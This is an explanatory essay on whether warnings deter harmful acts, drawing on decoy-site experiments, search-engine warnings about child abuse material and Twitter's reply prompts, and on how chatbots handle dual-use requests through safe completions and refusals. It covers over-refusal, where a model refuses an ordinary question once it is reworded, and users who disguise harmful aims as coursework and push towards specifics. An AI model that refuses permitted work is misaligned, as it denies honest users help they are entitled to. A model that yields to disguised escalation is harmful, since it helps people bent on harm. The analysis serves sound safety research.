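A message can still deter people if it makes them afraid of getting caught, reminds them of the victim, or gives them a moment to reconsider. Researchers have tested such messages mainly on people looking for illegal or exploitative sexual images and on people about to post insults.

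### Experiments with decoy websites

To study whether warnings could stop people from viewing images of child sexual abuse, researchers needed a legal substitute. In *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2022) used "barely legal" pornography, which plays on the youth of adult performers. They created a men's fitness website and used it to advertise a fake "barely legal" site, which 419 people tried to visit. A computer randomly sent 100 of them straight to the site's entrance page and showed the others one of four warnings first.

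*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) used the same method with 528 people and a fake site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. The warning said that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, and some people also saw a short animation of a man getting arrested. A third experiment, with 474 people, compared a deterrent message with messages about getting help (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*).

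| Experiment | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" site, four warnings | 73% | 48% to 62% | 15% to 34% |
| Image-sharing site, with and without animation | 60% | 38% to 43% | 28% to 37% |
| "Barely legal" site, deterrence or help | About 75% | 35% to 47% | 37% to 53% |

These are good experiments because visitors were randomly assigned to see a warning or not, and didn't know they were being studied. In the first one, the most effective messages said that police could trace the visitor's internet address or that the material might be illegal. Messages about harm to viewers or victims deterred fewer people. The best messages gave readers a reason to protect themselves, much as a browser warning does. Offers of help also worked in the third experiment, so fear of punishment isn't the only thing that can stop people.

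In the second experiment, 79% of the 215 people who went past a warning to the entrance page then tried to enter, compared with 64% of the 96 who reached the page without a warning. The warnings had apparently turned away many of the people who were least sure about entering.

Clicking on an advertisement takes little commitment, however, and the researchers couldn't see whether people who turned back looked for similar material elsewhere.

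### Warnings backed by a block

In February 2021, the pornography site Pornhub began showing a warning to people in the United Kingdom who searched for terms linked to child sexual abuse. A year later it added a simple chatbot that directed them to a confidential helpline. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, examined about 2.2 million sessions with at least one warning. Almost 82% of those sessions had only one warning, and the share of searches that triggered warnings fell during the project. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 490 recorded visits to the helpline's website.

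These searches could not have succeeded, though. The Internet Watch Foundation (2022), a British charity that developed the chatbot, quotes Pornhub's statement that banned terms "yield zero results". Many people would stop repeating a search that finds nothing, with or without a warning. The researchers also had no data from before the first warning, and they counted sessions rather than people, so one person could appear several times.

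Google Search is a better comparison. In February 2025, Google replaced a notice focused on reporting illegal images with one that covered the consequences of looking for them and linked to sources of help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than a million search sessions from before and after the change, comparing nine countries that got the new notice with five where Google showed none. With the new notice, the share of sessions with a repeat search was 3.8 percentage points lower than it would have been with the old one. People clicked through to help in 0.73% of sessions. Google filtered out illegal results throughout.

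The search engine Ahmia covers sites on Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. In *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) studied more than three million warnings on Ahmia over 140 days. After a redesign, the share of warnings that led to a click on a link to help rose from 8.73% to 15.67%, and messages about harm to children did best. But the researchers detected no fall in the share of searches that set off a warning. Threats of tracing are less believable on Tor, and people who go to the trouble of using it may be more committed. Ahmia, too, blocks the searches it warns about.

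All three companies had already refused to provide what the user wanted. Their figures show what a message can add to a refusal, but not how many people would have stopped if they could have reached the material by clicking past the warning.

### A pause before an insult

In early 2021, Twitter tested a prompt that asked people whether they wanted to review a reply before posting it if software flagged it as possibly offensive. The prompt didn't block the reply, so the writer could edit it, delete it or send it anyway. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, randomly divided 219,052 users into a group that got these prompts and a group that didn't.

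Over six weeks, users who got prompts sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, and the total number of replies didn't fall significantly. Writers sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. Only about a third of the revisions made a reply less offensive. In others, the writer changed nothing of substance or just put asterisks in a swear word.

The prompt was rarely a false alarm. In an earlier check, human reviewers judged that 95% of the replies that would have triggered it were toxic. Even so, the prompt lost some of its effect with repetition. Writers cancelled 11% of replies at the first prompt and fewer at each later one.

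### Who turns back

Messages seem to work best on people who are acting on impulse or are unsure about continuing. Katsaros and colleagues designed their prompt for people in a "hot state", who might regret a reply an hour later. The decoy sites deterred people who were hesitant. But Scanlan and colleagues found a small group of 5,637 sessions on Pornhub in which people kept searching no matter how many warnings they saw.

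In the interviews with offenders reported in *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, most participants had never seen a deterrent message, and those who had seen one didn't find it effective. One recalled a warning about illegal images and said, "I carried on." But such interviews make warnings look less effective than they are, because anyone a warning stopped before they offended would not have been in the study.

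Twitter users who went on to trigger five or more prompts were as likely to cancel their first offensive reply as users who triggered only one, so repeat offenders aren't always determined to offend.

Some people who ask a chatbot for help with harming someone may be angry and calm down later, and a warning could dissuade them. It is much less likely to dissuade someone who has planned an attack for months, and that is the person who matters most for the gravest harms.

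### Giving only the harmless part

AI developers have looked for a middle course that doesn't depend on a caveat. OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's models to judge the intent behind a request and then either answer in full or refuse. This works badly for "dual-use" requests, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a technical question about pyrotechnics. OpenAI's o3 model answered it in full, but refused when the same question was worded slightly more suspiciously.

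For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to training the model on the safety of its answer. An automatic grader scores each practice answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, *h*, and for safety, *s*. The model's reward is:

r = h × s

In an invented example, complete instructions for something dangerous score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so the reward is 0.1. An answer that explains the general principle, says what it leaves out and suggests a safer alternative scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so the reward is 0.6. Training therefore favors the last kind of answer, which OpenAI calls a safe completion.

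OpenAI's policy for requests about wrongdoing treats an answer as unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Adding a warning doesn't make dangerous instructions safe by that test, because the instructions still lower the barrier just as much. For example, the policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves commonly work, but not detailed guidance. If users say they intend to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

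Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 real ChatGPT requests that raised safety questions. GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two otherwise identical models, one with safe-completion training and one with the older method. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on malicious ones.

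It was also more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious requests. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which by definition gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with some safety advice the next one up.

Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared GPT-5's and o3's answers to 2,000 requests on illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%. GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful. On a set of biology requests, AI graders rated 14.7% of them moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. OpenAI ran all these tests on its own models, but the human ratings and the matched pair of models make the overall result fairly convincing.

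*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps a model's refusals but steers the model towards explaining them and offering constructive alternatives.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It contains a few hard constraints, including that Claude should never give significant help to an attack with biological weapons. Anthropic explains that firm rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but that people or models can apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. Outside the hard constraints, Claude is supposed to weigh each case, and the constitution treats needless caveats as a fault. So no warning can make an answer that breaks a hard constraint acceptable, and on ordinary requests a warning has to be useful to the reader.

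### How users react to refusals

Partial answers from a chatbot produced less than half as much negative reaction as flat refusals in *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of 480 people. Each participant saw eight requests and had to imagine having the innocent or harmful motive given for each. The chatbot either refused flatly, refused with reasons, suggested a safer topic, answered partially or answered completely.

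Participants liked complete answers best, even when the motive was harmful, and the motive barely affected their ratings. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to when a chatbot should refuse. A company that trained its models only on users' ratings would teach them to help even people with harmful aims.

The partial answers in this experiment were deliberately vague and didn't mention that anything was missing. GPT-5's reply to the pyrotechnics question said which details it was withholding. That may be more irritating, but an honest user needs to know that an answer is incomplete before relying on it. Zheng and colleagues didn't test a complete answer with a warning attached, so we can't tell whether users would prefer that to a partial answer.

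### Does refusing achieve anything?

A refusal may seem pointless if people can find the information by searching or get it from another model. For example, *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* (2024) found that 21 of 26 search engines on Tor returned child sexual abuse material, so someone blocked by Ahmia, a Tor search engine, can easily use another.

This is a strong argument against refusing to repeat common knowledge. It is weaker when the chatbot would do more than a search engine, for example by adapting instructions to the user's situation or working out why an attempt failed. OpenAI's policy counts such troubleshooting as a form of help. The impulsive people whom a message can deter are also the least likely to look for a second source. And if every company answered because its competitors would, a second source would be easy to find.

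Partial answers have a different weakness. They may still help someone with bad intentions, who could learn from a general overview what to search for next. Yuan and colleagues note that people often disguise a harmful aim as coursework or security research, then push the conversation from general points towards specifics. OpenAI's graders judged each answer separately, so the results don't show what a patient user could assemble from many harmless-looking ones. But the older method was worse in this respect, because a model trained to judge intent gave a well-disguised request a complete answer.

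The most common complaint about refusals is that they penalize honest people. Students, novelists, nurses and locksmiths all have reasons to ask about dangerous subjects, and for most such questions they probably far outnumber the people who mean harm. A warning delays them by a few seconds instead of denying them the answer. Even a warning can be unpleasant, though, if it implies that the reader is a criminal. Google's notice about illegal images also appeared to people who were only looking for news stories about the crime.

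### Severity, added help and who is asking

The calculation in the previous section assumed that the harm comes from wrong answers. Here a correct answer does the damage, so the sum needs different terms. Let *q* be the share of askers who would misuse the answer, *u* the share of those misuses that couldn't happen without it, *H* the harm from each, and *w* the share of misusers whom a warning deters. If an honest asker gains *B*, answering with a warning is better than refusing when

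(1 − q)B > q × u × (1 − w) × H

The table uses invented figures, with *B* set at 1 and a warning that deters half of the misusers. Half is about the best result from any of the decoy websites, so this assumption favors the warning.

| Request | Would misuse it (q) | Misuse depends on the answer (u) | Harm (H) | Expected harm without a warning | Expected harm with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overview of how thieves steal cars | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
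| Detailed help with defeating a common security measure | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1,500 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Detailed help with a mass-casualty weapon | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 100 million | 10 | 5 |

The chatbot should answer the first request without a warning, which would only be a nuisance. It should refuse the third, even though only one in a million of the people asking would misuse the answer. The warning changes the decision only for the second request, and only if it deters more than a third of the misusers. Twitter's prompt, which led people to cancel or tone down about 17% of the replies it covered, wouldn't be enough.

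As with risks to the user, a warning affects whether to answer or refuse only for borderline requests, because halving the expected harm matters little when severity varies between requests by a factor of thousands or millions.

A partial answer can do better in the middle case. Suppose it gives honest askers 70% of the benefit and is essential to only 1 in 100 misuses. The expected benefit is about 0.69 and the expected harm 0.15, for a net gain of 0.54, compared with 0.24 for the full answer with a warning.

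Who is asking can matter as much as what they ask. If the second request came through a service open only to verified security staff, and 1 in 10,000 of them would misuse the answer, the expected harm would be 0.015 and the chatbot could answer in full without a warning. But if a user has just said that they want to hurt someone, *q* may be close to 1 instead of 1 in 100, so even a small amount of help could do more harm than good.
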